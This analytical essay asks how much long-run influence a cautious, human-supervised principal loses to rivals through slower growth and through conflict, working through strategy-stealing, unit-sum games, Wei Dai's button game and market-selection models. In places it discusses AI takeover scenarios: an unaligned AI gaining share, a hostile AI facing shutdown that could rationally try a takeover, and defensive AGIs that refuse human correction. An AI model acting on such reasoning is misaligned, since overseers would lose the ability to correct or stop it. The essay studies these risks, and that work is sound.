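# How much long-run influence is decided by conflict rather than by growth

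## What does it mean for influence to be won by growth or by conflict?

Suppose two countries of equal strength hand much of the work of government, industry and defence to AI systems. One requires a human official to approve every major decision those systems make, while its rival lets them act at once. The approval rule slows the first country down, and how much that matters in the long run depends on how the two compete. If each gains influence mainly by growing, through investment, invention and trade, the delay leaves the first country somewhat poorer, but it still has a say in what happens next. If the outcome is decided by a war, a coup, or a race to a technology that gives its owner control over everyone else, the country could lose all its influence because of a few hours' delay.

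Legislators have begun to draft rules of this kind. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill, which would require military personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Operators would also need to be able to step in and stop the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the restraint is partial. As of mid-October the bill was not yet law. The full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

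Requiring human approval is a handicap because it takes time. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some forces have already skipped human approval. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets.

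In economics, a principal is the party an agent acts for. When the agents are AI systems, the principal may be a person, a group or a state. A restrained principal gives up some competitive advantage because it is cautious, has scruples, deliberates slowly or wants to keep decisions in human hands. Calling a principal restrained doesn't imply that it is morally better than others, since even a cruel government can deliberate slowly.

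Restraint is also a different problem from getting an AI to do what its principal wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). It may be hard to point an AI system at good aims, and a principal who takes that trouble is at a disadvantage. But even if engineers removed that disadvantage entirely, the content of the aims would create another. If a principal forbids lying and stealing and its AI obeys perfectly, a rival without the rule still has more moves to choose from.

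### Shares and totals

Money, land, computing power, soldiers and allies can all change what happens later, and most of them can serve almost any aim. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, wrote of "flexible" influence, meaning resources and power whose use the holder can decide later. Flexibility mattered to him because people do not yet know what they want from the far future. Influence is no longer flexible once someone has used it up. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog essay, points out that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, gains no further power by making them.

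A party's share of influence is its fraction of all the influence that anyone has over the long-run future. Shares add to one whatever happens to the total, so everyone can get richer while shares change a lot. The same essay describes an investor with $100 who mistakenly gives $50 to a competing firm. The investor's money doubles every year and the firm's triples. After ten years the investor has $51,200, about a thousand times the $50 left after the mistake, but less than 2 per cent of the combined wealth.

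Game theorists would call this interaction positive-sum in dollars, because it can leave all parties better off in absolute terms, but constant-sum in shares, because the payoffs add up to the same total however the players act. A constant-sum game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, since subtracting an equal part of the total from each player's payoff makes the payoffs add up to zero without changing anyone's incentives. When the total is one, the game is called unit-sum. Jessica Taylor used this form in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* to prove how large a share a majority can secure.

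Competition is negative-sum when it destroys part of what the parties compete for. Carlsmith gives arms races as an example. Each side builds an arsenal to counter the other's, though both would rather have kept their arsenals small and spent the savings elsewhere. Neither side wants the waste, so both have a reason to agree to stop. A rival that profits from its opponent's scruples has no such reason, and Carlsmith therefore treats waste as an easier problem than inherent competitive disadvantage. Such a disadvantage changes the rivals' relative wealth, while waste can leave it unchanged, as when a war destroys a fifth of each country's wealth.

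Shares are the wrong measure for most purposes. A population that wants hospitals and schools should prefer a smaller share of a much larger economy. Christiano's reason for looking at shares applies only to the very long run. He argues that what is ultimately achievable depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet influence. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but present decisions shift the date by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. If the eventual total is more or less fixed, what people do now matters mainly by changing whose preferences will guide its use. He makes an exception for extinction, which shares would not measure properly.

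### The optimistic claim

On the optimistic view, a principal that shows restraint loses only a small part of its share. This claim appears in Christiano's post only in the last of eleven ways in which a larger argument could fail. That argument starts with an unaligned AI, one whose aims are not those of the people it should serve, controlling 1 per cent of resources and humans controlling the other 99. Christiano hopes that humans will then direct at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources in the long run. He relies on the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much.

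The eleventh difficulty is that people want things besides influence over the far future, such as holidays and care for their parents. Suppose an AI holds 1 per cent of resources and puts all of it into shaping the future, while humans hold the other 99 per cent and put in only a tenth. The AI's share of influence then rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent (1 out of 10.9), which Christiano rounds to 10. He regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could perhaps reverse by taxing those who save.

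Scruples fit less neatly into that picture because they concern how a party gets resources, not how it divides its income between spending and saving. Christiano concedes that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. If the scruples are strong, he writes, the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He mostly expects these effects to be small, because short-term preferences "will mostly be compatible with defense and resource acquisition", but he is not confident about it.

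Christiano does not derive this judgement about size. He offers one reason for it, the expected compatibility, but no model or estimate that would produce a figure. He also does not say in this passage that growth will matter more than conflict, though a claim like that would make the judgement much easier to accept. Scruples seldom stop anyone from buying shares in a good company. It is less clear that they are as harmless to a country's defence, and Christiano's sentence covers both cases. Elsewhere in the post he raises threats and destructive conflict as a separate problem, and he has no strong view about how severe it is.

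In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected to its relaxed tone, arguing that even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could deprive humanity of much of the potential value of the universe. Wei Dai also doubted that an AI that defers to its user can keep up with one that does not, and used chess to explain why. Someone playing against a superhuman program may see that it is taking the better squares, but can only counter it by handing every move to a program of their own.

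In Christiano's answer, the human keeps control of broad preferences, such as wanting more resources and wanting to stay in charge of them, and the AI may pursue these with all the planning ability its rivals have. This seems right, but it protects only principals who are content to set the aims and let the AI choose how to pursue them. A country whose officials approve every major decision is closer to Wei Dai's chess player. Requiring approval may do little harm in ordinary business, where delaying an investment by a day loses a day's return, but a missile defence that has to wait a day is useless.

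*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes a harsher view. It predicts that states seeking more international influence will probably commission the most powerful AI systems, and that states which do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. Christiano could accept most of this, since he too thinks that the unscrupulous may gain on the rest. The two positions differ on how much influence restrained states would lose and how fast, but the paper's prediction would hold whether those states lost 2 per cent of their share or all of it.

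### What conflict settles and what restraint costs

Wars and coups can settle most influence without making restraint ruinous, because a restrained principal may do no worse in them than an unrestrained one. The harm from restraint in conflict depends both on how much influence conflict settles and on how much worse the principal does in conflict because of its restraint.

A lottery shows this most clearly. *Donor lottery*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, describes an arrangement some charitable givers use. In its example, ten people with $1,000 each pool their money and draw a name from a hat, and the winner decides where all $10,000 goes. Each person has a one in ten chance of directing $10,000, so the expected amount they direct is the $1,000 they put in. Now suppose the parties are states, the pool is the whole world, and each state's chance of winning equals the share it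 enters with. One draw settles everything, but a state that enters with 45 per cent still has an expected share of 45 per cent afterwards. Being cautious rather than ruthless doesn't lower that expected share, because the odds depend only on what each state enters with. The state may still hate the arrangement, since it will more likely than not end up with nothing.

Each side's conduct affects its chance of winning a war, so restraint can reduce the share of influence it expects to hold afterwards. In a winner-takes-all contest, the expected loss is roughly the amount at stake multiplied by the fall in the restrained side's chance of winning. If two equal powers fight for everything and restraint lowers one side's chance from 50 to 45 per cent, that side loses five percentage points of expected share, a tenth of what it had. If they fight over a province that holds 2 per cent of the world's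 influence, and restraint turns an even chance into certain defeat, the loss is one percentage point. The stakes therefore limit how much a side can lose through restraint, but estimating the actual loss also requires knowing how far restraint lowers its chance of winning.

Growth and conflict can then go into one simple account. Call a conflict decisive if its loser keeps little or no influence and cannot win it back. Then:

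expected final share = share left after growth × chance of surviving every decisive conflict

Suppose a restrained principal starts with half of all influence, and slower growth cuts its share to 45 per cent. If it then faces a single conflict with a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, its expected share falls to 40.5 per cent. It has lost 5 points to slower growth and an expected 4.5 to conflict, so the two matter about equally. If it instead faces seven such conflicts in a row, each with the same 10 per cent risk if it has survived the earlier ones, its chance of surviving them all is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. Its expected share is then about 21.5 per cent, slightly less than half of the 45 per cent it had before the conflicts.

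Restraint accounts for only part of that loss, because the principal would run risks without it too. The fair comparison is therefore with the same principal acting without restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that without restraint it would have kept its full 50 per cent through the period of growth and faced an 8 per cent risk in each conflict.

| | Without restraint | With restraint |
|---|---|---|
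| Share left after growth | 50% | 45% |
| Risk of total loss in each conflict | 8% | 10% |
| Expected share after one conflict | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Expected share after seven conflicts | 27.9% | 21.5% |

Over seven conflicts, the restrained principal loses more than half of its expected share to the risk of conflict, but it would have faced most of that risk without restraint. The two percentage points of risk that restraint adds to each conflict account for a loss of about 14 per cent, on top of the 10 per cent lost through slower growth. Someone who thinks restraint sacrifices little influence can therefore accept that the future holds many decisive conflicts, provided that restraint barely changes the odds in each.

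The account assumes that losers keep nothing and survivors gain nothing. The second assumption suits one-sided dangers, such as a surprise attack in which the attacker loses little if it fails. It is wrong for a fight to the finish, where the winner takes the loser's share. Applied to the world lottery, it would mean multiplying a 45 per cent share by a 45 per cent chance of winning, which gives about 20 per cent. The true expectation is 45 per cent, because the winner takes everything. A principal with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, a 10 per cent chance of taking everything and an 80 per cent chance of keeping its 45 per cent share can expect 46 per cent, slightly more than without conflict.

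The two factors in the product also affect each other. If restraint slows a country's growth, the country has less to spend on defence and may later face worse odds in war. But a country that keeps its share while everyone grows can pay for a lot of protection, even if a human official has to approve each purchase.

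## Does the argument for keeping one's share need a fixed total?

The proof behind Christiano's optimism assumes a contest over a fixed total, even though that sounds like the worst setting for a restrained principal, which loses whatever its rivals gain. Jessica Taylor showed that a large majority can keep its share by copying whatever the minority does, provided that the shares add up to one and every player can make the same moves. A restrained principal has a problem when it cannot or will not make a move that its rivals can, and the problem is of a different kind when somebody can also destroy part of the total.

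### How copying protects a majority

Taylor's game can have any number of players. Each picks an action from the same list, and a rule then divides one unit of influence among them. The division may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. No share can be negative. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players had swapped actions, they would have swapped shares, and nobody else's share would have changed.

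Suppose 990 of 1,000 players form a coalition. The other ten choose their actions by some lottery, and the coalition knows how the lottery works but not its outcome. The coalition splits into 99 groups of ten, and each group runs its own separate copy of the lottery. All hundred groups now choose their actions in the same way, so a rule that treats players alike gives each group the same expected share. Since the shares add up to 100 per cent, each group expects 1 per cent and the coalition expects 99 per cent. The unknown fact makes no difference, because it affects all hundred groups equally.

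More generally, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the shares. If the coalition doesn't divide evenly into groups, the spare players can do anything, because their shares can't fall below zero and the outsiders still expect no more than 1/k. The groups don't have to share secrets with one another, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the outsiders have. This matters because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

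The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from an older argument about board games. If both players have the same moves and an extra piece never hurts its owner, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the second player's plan. The argument doesn't apply to chess, where sometimes every available move makes a player's position worse.

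Spare players can leave a coalition with less than its proportional share. Readers of Taylor's proof found a symmetric zero-sum game in which a majority always loses. Five players each choose red or blue, everyone who picked the more popular colour pays $1, and those who picked the other colour split the money. Three players form a coalition, and the other two agree to choose different colours. If all three coalition members pick the same colour, they lose $3 between them. They do best by splitting two and one, which costs them $2 and wins back $1.50. Adding $1 to each player's result and dividing by five turns the results into shares. The coalition has 60 per cent of the players but gets 50 per cent of the total. That is the lowest share Taylor's result permits, because a coalition of three has only one full pair that can copy the opposing pair.

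The possible shortfall shrinks as the majority grows. A minority with 40 per cent of the players might get half the shares, but one with 30 per cent can expect at most a third, and one with 1 per cent only 1 per cent.

Minorities have no such protection. Taylor also described a game in which every player names a number, and those who named the most popular number divide the whole prize equally. A coalition of 51 players out of 101 can secretly pick a number between 1 and 1,000 at random and all name it. Each outsider has one chance in a thousand of guessing it, so the 50 outsiders together can expect less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the prize. A bare majority therefore takes nearly everything, even though the game is symmetric and its total is fixed. A country with 45 per cent of the world's influence could not protect its share in such a game by being ruthless if its rivals had united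 against it.

### What the fixed total adds

Copying would make the groups equal even if the total could change, because a hundred groups that behave identically in any symmetric game expect equal amounts. A fixed total keeps that amount from shrinking. Without one, the world could be ruined, and a hundredth of it might be worth nothing.

The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, illustrates this. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, studied a player who copies the opponent's last move whenever the opponent did better. Both drivers get 3 points if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose the copier begins by swerving and the opponent always drives straight. The opponent takes a lead of 3 points, but the copier then drives straight too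 and the lead never grows. In relative terms, the copier has done almost as well as anyone could. But both players get 0 in every later round, when they could have had 3 each. An opponent who wanted points for their own sake, rather than just to be ahead, would have kept swerving.

Duersch and colleagues also proved that in finite symmetric two-player games, a player who copies can fall behind the opponent without limit only where moves beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. There, someone who repeats the opponent's last winning move can lose every round, because the opponent can always play whatever beats it. Taylor's majority avoids this problem by copying the minority's lottery before seeing any move. A country whose officials take a week to approve each response is more like the player who always repeats last week's winning move. If weapons and countermeasures beat one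 another in a cycle, that country could lose round after round even though it can build everything its rival can. Copying also fails against a first strike that destroys the country before it can respond.

Differences in circumstances are also a problem, because what gains resources in one place may not gain them in another. Taylor therefore suggested reading an "action" as a way of turning one's own situation into a strategy, but admitted that it isn't obvious how to copy such a thing. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) supports this concern. It considers two groups playing identical games side by side, where a player in one group copies the player with the same role in the other. For example, an employee might set her firm's apple juice production by copying a colleague in charge of orange juice. The copier can be sure of doing at least as well as the colleague only if the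 payoff from each action doesn't depend on what competitors do. Hardly any contest between states meets that condition, since a country that copies a distant country's defence policy still has to deal with its own neighbours.

### Threats, recklessness and scruples

Christiano listed eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail. Most of them break the symmetry and leave the total alone.

| What fails | Difficulties on Christiano's list |
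|---|---|
| Symmetry | Some aims are easier to build into AI than others; values drift between generations; institutions develop aims of their own; humans are physically fragile; humans are open to manipulation; some values are easier to argue for; agents with simple values coordinate more easily; people have other preferences, including scruples |
| Symmetry and the fixed total | Some parties can gain by threatening destruction; some parties are reckless |
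| Neither, as far as Christiano can see | Much of humanity's influence might run through simulations |

The sorting is rough. An AI that exploits human fragility by threatening to release a plague, for instance, endangers the total as well.

Scruples about means can do harm even when the total is not at risk. Take rock-paper-scissors again, with one point for a win and half a point each for a draw, and suppose one player refuses to play scissors. The opponent can then play paper without any risk of losing, and mix in some scissors to beat the first player's paper. If both play as well as they can, the scrupulous player's expected share drops from a half to a third. Refusing a useless move would not have lowered it. How much a scruple lowers a player's share in a fixed-total contest therefore depends on how useful the forbidden move is. Taylor's theorem can't be used to estimate this, because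 it applies only when no moves are forbidden.

Christiano raises the concern that some parties may not care whether the world survives, and so could use productive but dangerous methods that cautious parties avoid. Overall he doesn't think this recklessness is a big deal, because it seems much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident, though he adds that future technology could change this.

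But a small party can gain from endangering everyone even if it isn't indifferent to extinction. For example, a group with 1 per cent of all influence might be able to double its share by doing something with a 1 per cent risk of destroying everything. Its expected share would then rise from 1 to 1.98 per cent. The 99 other groups in Taylor's construction could copy it. If they did, nobody's share would change, but the world would run a hundred separate risks and have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. The 99 groups would do far better to refuse and let their combined share slip from 99 to 98 per cent. Allowing for the risk of destruction, they could then expect about 97 per cent of the original total, against 36 per cent if they copied.

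Some reckless parties mostly endanger themselves. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast in AI is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If that is right, a principal that slows down to keep control of its AI gives up less than it appears to, because its faster rival may lose control of its own.

Threats are harder for a majority to withstand. In Christiano's example, 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this threat because it already has nearly everything and would lose 99 times as much as the minority if the world were destroyed. If it gives in, its share falls from 99 to 50 per cent without any fighting.

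### Wei Dai's button game

Wei Dai devised a game to show how a cautious player can lose everything to a less cautious one even when both plan perfectly. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and the ruin of both at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, but B values a victory by A at 0.

A moves first and can press a button, surrender or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. Surrendering makes the other player the winner. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing the button now gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If B also passes, each player has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

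It is easiest to start from B's turn. B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so B will press. A can foresee this and compares three numbers:

- pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8;
- passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because B will then press;
- surrendering is worth 2.

A surrenders. Nobody has pressed the button or destroyed anything, and B has won outright.

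Dai considered only this pairing, but the same payoffs also determine the outcomes of the other pairings. Here, a "cautious" player is one that values its rival's victory at 2, like A, and a "ruthless" player is one that values it at 0, like B.

| First player | Second player | What happens | First wins | Second wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Ruthless | First surrenders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
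| Ruthless | Cautious | First presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Ruthless | Ruthless | First presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Cautious | Cautious | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Two cautious players share the chances evenly and run no risk. Against a ruthless player, a cautious one never wins, whoever goes first. If B had been cautious, A would have passed and expected 2.5. B's ruthlessness lowers that by only half a point by A's own values, but A's influence falls more sharply, from an even chance of winning to none. A's surrender also depends on its finding B fairly tolerable. If A had valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would have pressed the button itself, so a restrained state that regards its rival as monstrous may well choose the gamble.

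Dai's explanation is that the game has no fixed total. That seems right but incomplete, because two cautious players face the same possible ruin and neither gives way. The difference between the players also matters, because the ability to ruin everything favors whoever minds ruin less. In a unit-sum game, both sides can't lose, so how much either feared that outcome wouldn't matter.

### Is the real contest close to unit-sum?

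Dai had complained that AI safety researchers rely on strategy-stealing too readily, and named Ryan Greenblatt as an example. Greenblatt replied that the situation is mostly unit-sum once people have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their principals intend. He argued that people who care about the very long run care mainly about resources, and that the quantity of resources is nearly fixed. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. He also granted that a party might have to defend itself in very unpleasant ways, such as living in a bunker sealed against engineered diseases and shutting out other people's ideas. This is a significant concession about restraint, because a population that won't live in bunkers has given up one way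 of defending itself.

Dai thought that large wars could destroy much of what the parties are competing for, and that even the possibility of war matters, because some parties can credibly threaten mutual destruction and more altruistic ones can't. Greenblatt and Dai also disagreed about whether a race to settle space would use up much of what the parties were competing for. Greenblatt thought the parties could fairly easily negotiate to avoid this. Dai pointed out that negotiation is also easy in the button game, where the players reach an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other, but the cautious player still loses.

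Dai's argument is logically stronger. Someone who watched a hundred cautious players surrender to a hundred ruthless ones would never see anything destroyed, and might reasonably conclude that the total was fixed. So evidence that little is wasted isn't enough to show that Taylor's argument applies. What makes a threat to ruin everything believable is a question for bargaining theory, but if few parties can make such a threat, Greenblatt could still be roughly right about the size of the problem.

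Carlsmith treats waste as an easier problem than inherent disadvantage, and hopes that better technology will help rivals make binding agreements to prevent waste. Inherent disadvantage arises when strategy-stealing fails. He gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. If strategy-stealing worked, the two could behave identically until the very end, when each would use its winnings differently, and neither would have an edge. In practice, the AI might gain an edge by using methods that cause enormous suffering, or save time by never reflecting on whether it is making a mistake.

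The button game combines possible waste with an inherent disadvantage, which suggests a limit to what coordination can do. An agreement can remove the waste but leave the disadvantage, because its terms depend on what each side could expect without it. If a scrupulous party wants its rival to give up a useful method, it has to offer something the rival values at least as much. That may be feasible if the method brings only a small gain. Carlsmith thinks it would not work at all with an agent that values expansion for its own sake.

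He therefore considers limiting competition itself, such as by forbidding anyone to create such agents or by capping military power. He thinks the best futures would need substantial limits of this kind, but this frightens him because an authority strong enough to impose them could become a tyranny or cause the world to stagnate.

### Can a majority simply stop the minority?

Christiano ends his post with a different answer. A majority doesn't have to copy anyone, because it "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Most societies treat theft this way. Honest shopkeepers keep their share of the town's wealth by paying for police, not by learning to steal. The same method could let principals keep many scruples with little loss, including some that would ruin a principal acting alone.

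It only works if the restrained are in the majority and can act together. When two equal powers face each other and one is restrained, there is no majority. A majority may also stop people who have done nothing wrong. In Taylor's number-naming game, 51 players form a coalition and take nearly everything from the other 50.

Restraint can make it harder to defend against a hostile AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defensive AI systems would act for people and companies who have to obey the law, which might forbid the steps needed to stop a hostile AI. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with abilities as broad as a person's) to fail as defenders in many scenarios, partly because attack may be easier than defence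 and partly because humans won't trust them enough. The remedies he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction. A principal who shows restraint by keeping humans in charge would have to give that up to rely on such AGIs.

A minority that expects to be stopped may also strike early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI facing shutdown could sensibly prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. An early attempt might even help the majority, because it would probably be weak and would serve as a warning. But early warning is no use against an attack that needs to succeed only once. A comment on Carlsmith's talk gives vacuum decay as the extreme case. If it is possible, someone with very few resources could destroy everything unless policing were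 effective everywhere. A majority could prevent that only by watching everyone before they had done anything, and many restrained principals would refuse to run such a system or live under it.

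## How much does restraint cost while everyone is growing?

If everyone grows at the same rate, everyone's share stays the same. Two countries that start with equal output and both double it every 30 years will still be equal after a thousand years. A restrained principal loses share only if restraint makes it grow more slowly than its rivals, and how much it loses then depends on how much growth remains.

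The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning a party's own share divided by its rival's. Level rivals have odds of 1, and a party with a third of the total has odds of 0.5. If the rival's growth rate is higher by d, then after T years:

odds at the end = odds at the start × e^(−dT)

If two rivals start out equal and one grows half a percentage point faster each year, the other's share of their combined total will fall to 38 per cent after a century and to 8 per cent after five centuries.

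Nobody knows how fast economies will grow once AI does most of the work, so it helps to drop time from the formula. Suppose restraint costs a fraction f of the growth rate, and the rival multiplies its output by G. The restrained party then multiplies its own output by G^(1−f), and:

odds at the end = odds at the start × G^(−f)

It makes no difference whether the growth takes ten years or a thousand.

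A billion is a natural value to try for G. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an economy that captured all the sun's energy might grow about a billionfold. That is roughly 30 doublings. If restraint lowers the growth rate by a tenth, the restrained party completes 27 doublings while its rival completes 30, and ends up about an eighth of its rival's size, with 11 per cent of the total. If restraint lowers the growth rate by only a hundredth, the party finishes 0.3 doublings behind and has 45 per cent of the total.

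The table shows the final share of a party that started level with a single rival.

| Growth rate lost to restraint | Rival grows tenfold | Rival grows a thousandfold | Rival grows a billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.4% | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| 5% | 47.1% | 41.4% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 44.3% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 25% | 36.0% | 15.1% | 0.6% |

If output doubles every 30 years, which is roughly the recent pace, tenfold growth takes about a century. The optimistic view holds up well over that period, since a party could give up a tenth of its growth rate and lose less than six points of share. Over a billionfold expansion it would lose most of its share, though it would be more than a hundred million times richer than when it began. Christiano's case for counting shares applies to the very long run, when a small difference in growth rates reduces the slower party's share the most.

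### One-off costs and repeated delays

A one-off loss doesn't compound. If a country loses a tenth of its output once through caution, and then grows as fast as its rival, its share of their combined output falls from 50 to 47.4 per cent and stays there. Christiano meant this kind of loss when he said that an AI that saves everything has a one-time advantage. Temporary restraint also has a fairly small effect. A country that gives up a tenth of its growth rate while its rival's output doubles three times, and then grows at the same rate as the rival, keeps about 45 per cent from then on.

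Human approval could delay growth once or repeatedly. A country that spends a month debating whether to adopt a technology loses a month's growth once. A country that requires a signature on every round of investment loses time in every round, and it falls behind more when rounds are short. Suppose the signature adds one day to each doubling of the economy. After a rival's thirtieth doubling, the country still has 48.6 per cent of their combined output if the rival doubles every year, 34 per cent if the rival doubles every 30 days, and 7 per cent if the rival doubles every week. Davidson finds it plausible that, near the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in mere weeks.

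Officials could get around this by approving general policies instead of single investments, or by reviewing decisions while the work goes ahead. Neither would satisfy someone who wants a human to authorise each step before it happens.

### How investors lose share without a fight

A party can lose nearly all its relative wealth even if nobody attacks, robs or deceives it. Economists have long suspected that markets move wealth from people who decide badly to people who decide well. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates this with a small market in which either event A or event B happens in each period. One security pays out if A happens, and another pays out if B happens. Each investor consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides the rest between the two securities according to how likely they think each event is.

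Suppose two outcomes, A and B, are equally likely in each period. One investor knows this and puts half of their investment on each. Another thinks A has a 60 per cent chance, and puts 60 per cent on A and 40 per cent on B. They start with equal wealth. Each A multiplies the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's by 1.2, and each B multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each leaves it at 0.96 of its earlier level. After 100 As and 100 Bs, the mistaken investor's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

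Impatience has the same effect. If two investors both hold correct beliefs, but one reinvests 96 per cent of their wealth each period and the other reinvests 95 per cent, the second has 26 per cent of their combined wealth after 100 periods and about 0.5 per cent after 500.

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in one number:

survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error

The discount factor is the weight a person gives to well-being in the next period relative to this one, and in the example it equals the fraction of wealth they reinvest. The belief error is the sum, over all events, of the true probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. It is zero for correct beliefs and positive for all others. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's ends up with a share of consumption that shrinks toward zero. Believing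 that A has a 60 per cent chance lowers an investor's index by about as much as reducing their discount factor from 0.99 to 0.97. A patient investor with wrong beliefs can therefore drive out an accurate one who consumes too much.

The losers agree to every trade. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves the result for every Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could do better by their own judgment without somebody else doing worse. Impatient investors consume early because they want to, and mistaken investors give up consumption in futures they think unlikely. A government that spends on its living citizens instead of investing may lose influence in the same way, and may have no reason to regret it.

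Some kinds of restraint would lower a principal's survival index. Heavy present spending counts as impatience, and a principal that won't let AI systems make its forecasts may hold less accurate beliefs. Disliking risk, however, makes no difference to who survives in this model. Another of Blume and Easley's examples, in which investors bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, helps to explain why bold bettors don't come out ahead. A correct bet returns double the stake. Someone who puts 60 per cent of their savings on heads and the rest on tails can expect to gain 4 per cent per toss. Someone who puts 90 per cent on heads can expect to gain 16 per cent, but loses four-fifths of their savings whenever the coin lands tails. Over a long run of tosses, the careful bettor's savings grow by about 2 per cent per toss, while the bold bettor's shrink by about a quarter. The bold bettor's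 high average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. But even an enormous fortune can't be more than 100 per cent of total wealth, so the bold bettor's expected share still falls towards zero.

All of this requires complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event at every date, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. For accuracy alone to decide who wins, everyone must also have the same discount factor. The investors in the model live forever, and none of them can use force.

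In incomplete markets, investors with accurate beliefs can lose out to over-optimistic ones. If the optimists push up the price of an asset, the accurate investors may sensibly consume more now and save less, and they then lose nearly all their relative wealth because they save so little.

The condition that resources stay bounded is a bigger problem here, because a growing economy violates it. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, warned that their conclusions may fail when total resources grow too quickly. Their later survey explains that growth adds a term to the survival index, which depends on how much people dislike consuming more in some periods than in others. People who dislike this strongly and expect to be richer later have little reason to save now, so they lose share to those who mind it less, even when they are equally patient and better informed. Standard models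 use one number for both this dislike and the dislike of risk, and the main result of *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) is a survival index that includes risk aversion alongside patience and accuracy. So cautious investors, who lose nothing through their caution in an economy of fixed size, can lose almost everything in one that grows fast. Blume and Easley attribute this to how people spread their consumption over time, not to their attitude to risk. A principal that dislikes gambling but saves as much as its rivals would therefore avoid this loss.

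### When larger economies grow faster

Growth need not be steady. Today an economy can use extra output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, it could turn output into labour and the labour into more output. Davidson thinks this loop would make growth speed up continually, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. He uses the equation:

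Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting output, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k is a constant that is the same for every economy. An economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

The equation is easier to use when written in terms of 1/Y, which falls by the same amount each year in every economy. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the follower with 40, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, to 600, 1/Y has fallen by 0.015 in both economies. The follower's 1/Y has gone from 0.025 to 0.010, so its output is 100, and the leader has 86 per cent of the total. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, to 6,000, the follower's output has nearly tripled, to about 118, but its share of the total has fallen from 40 per cent to 2 per cent.

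The leader's relative advantage grows because it stays a fixed number of years ahead while growth speeds up. If its economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's while both grow at 3 per cent a year, it is about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

Restraint reduces an economy's final share much more when growth is accelerating than when it is steady. The next table again starts with two economies of equal size and gives the final share of the restrained one. In the accelerating case, "lower growth" means a lower value of k.

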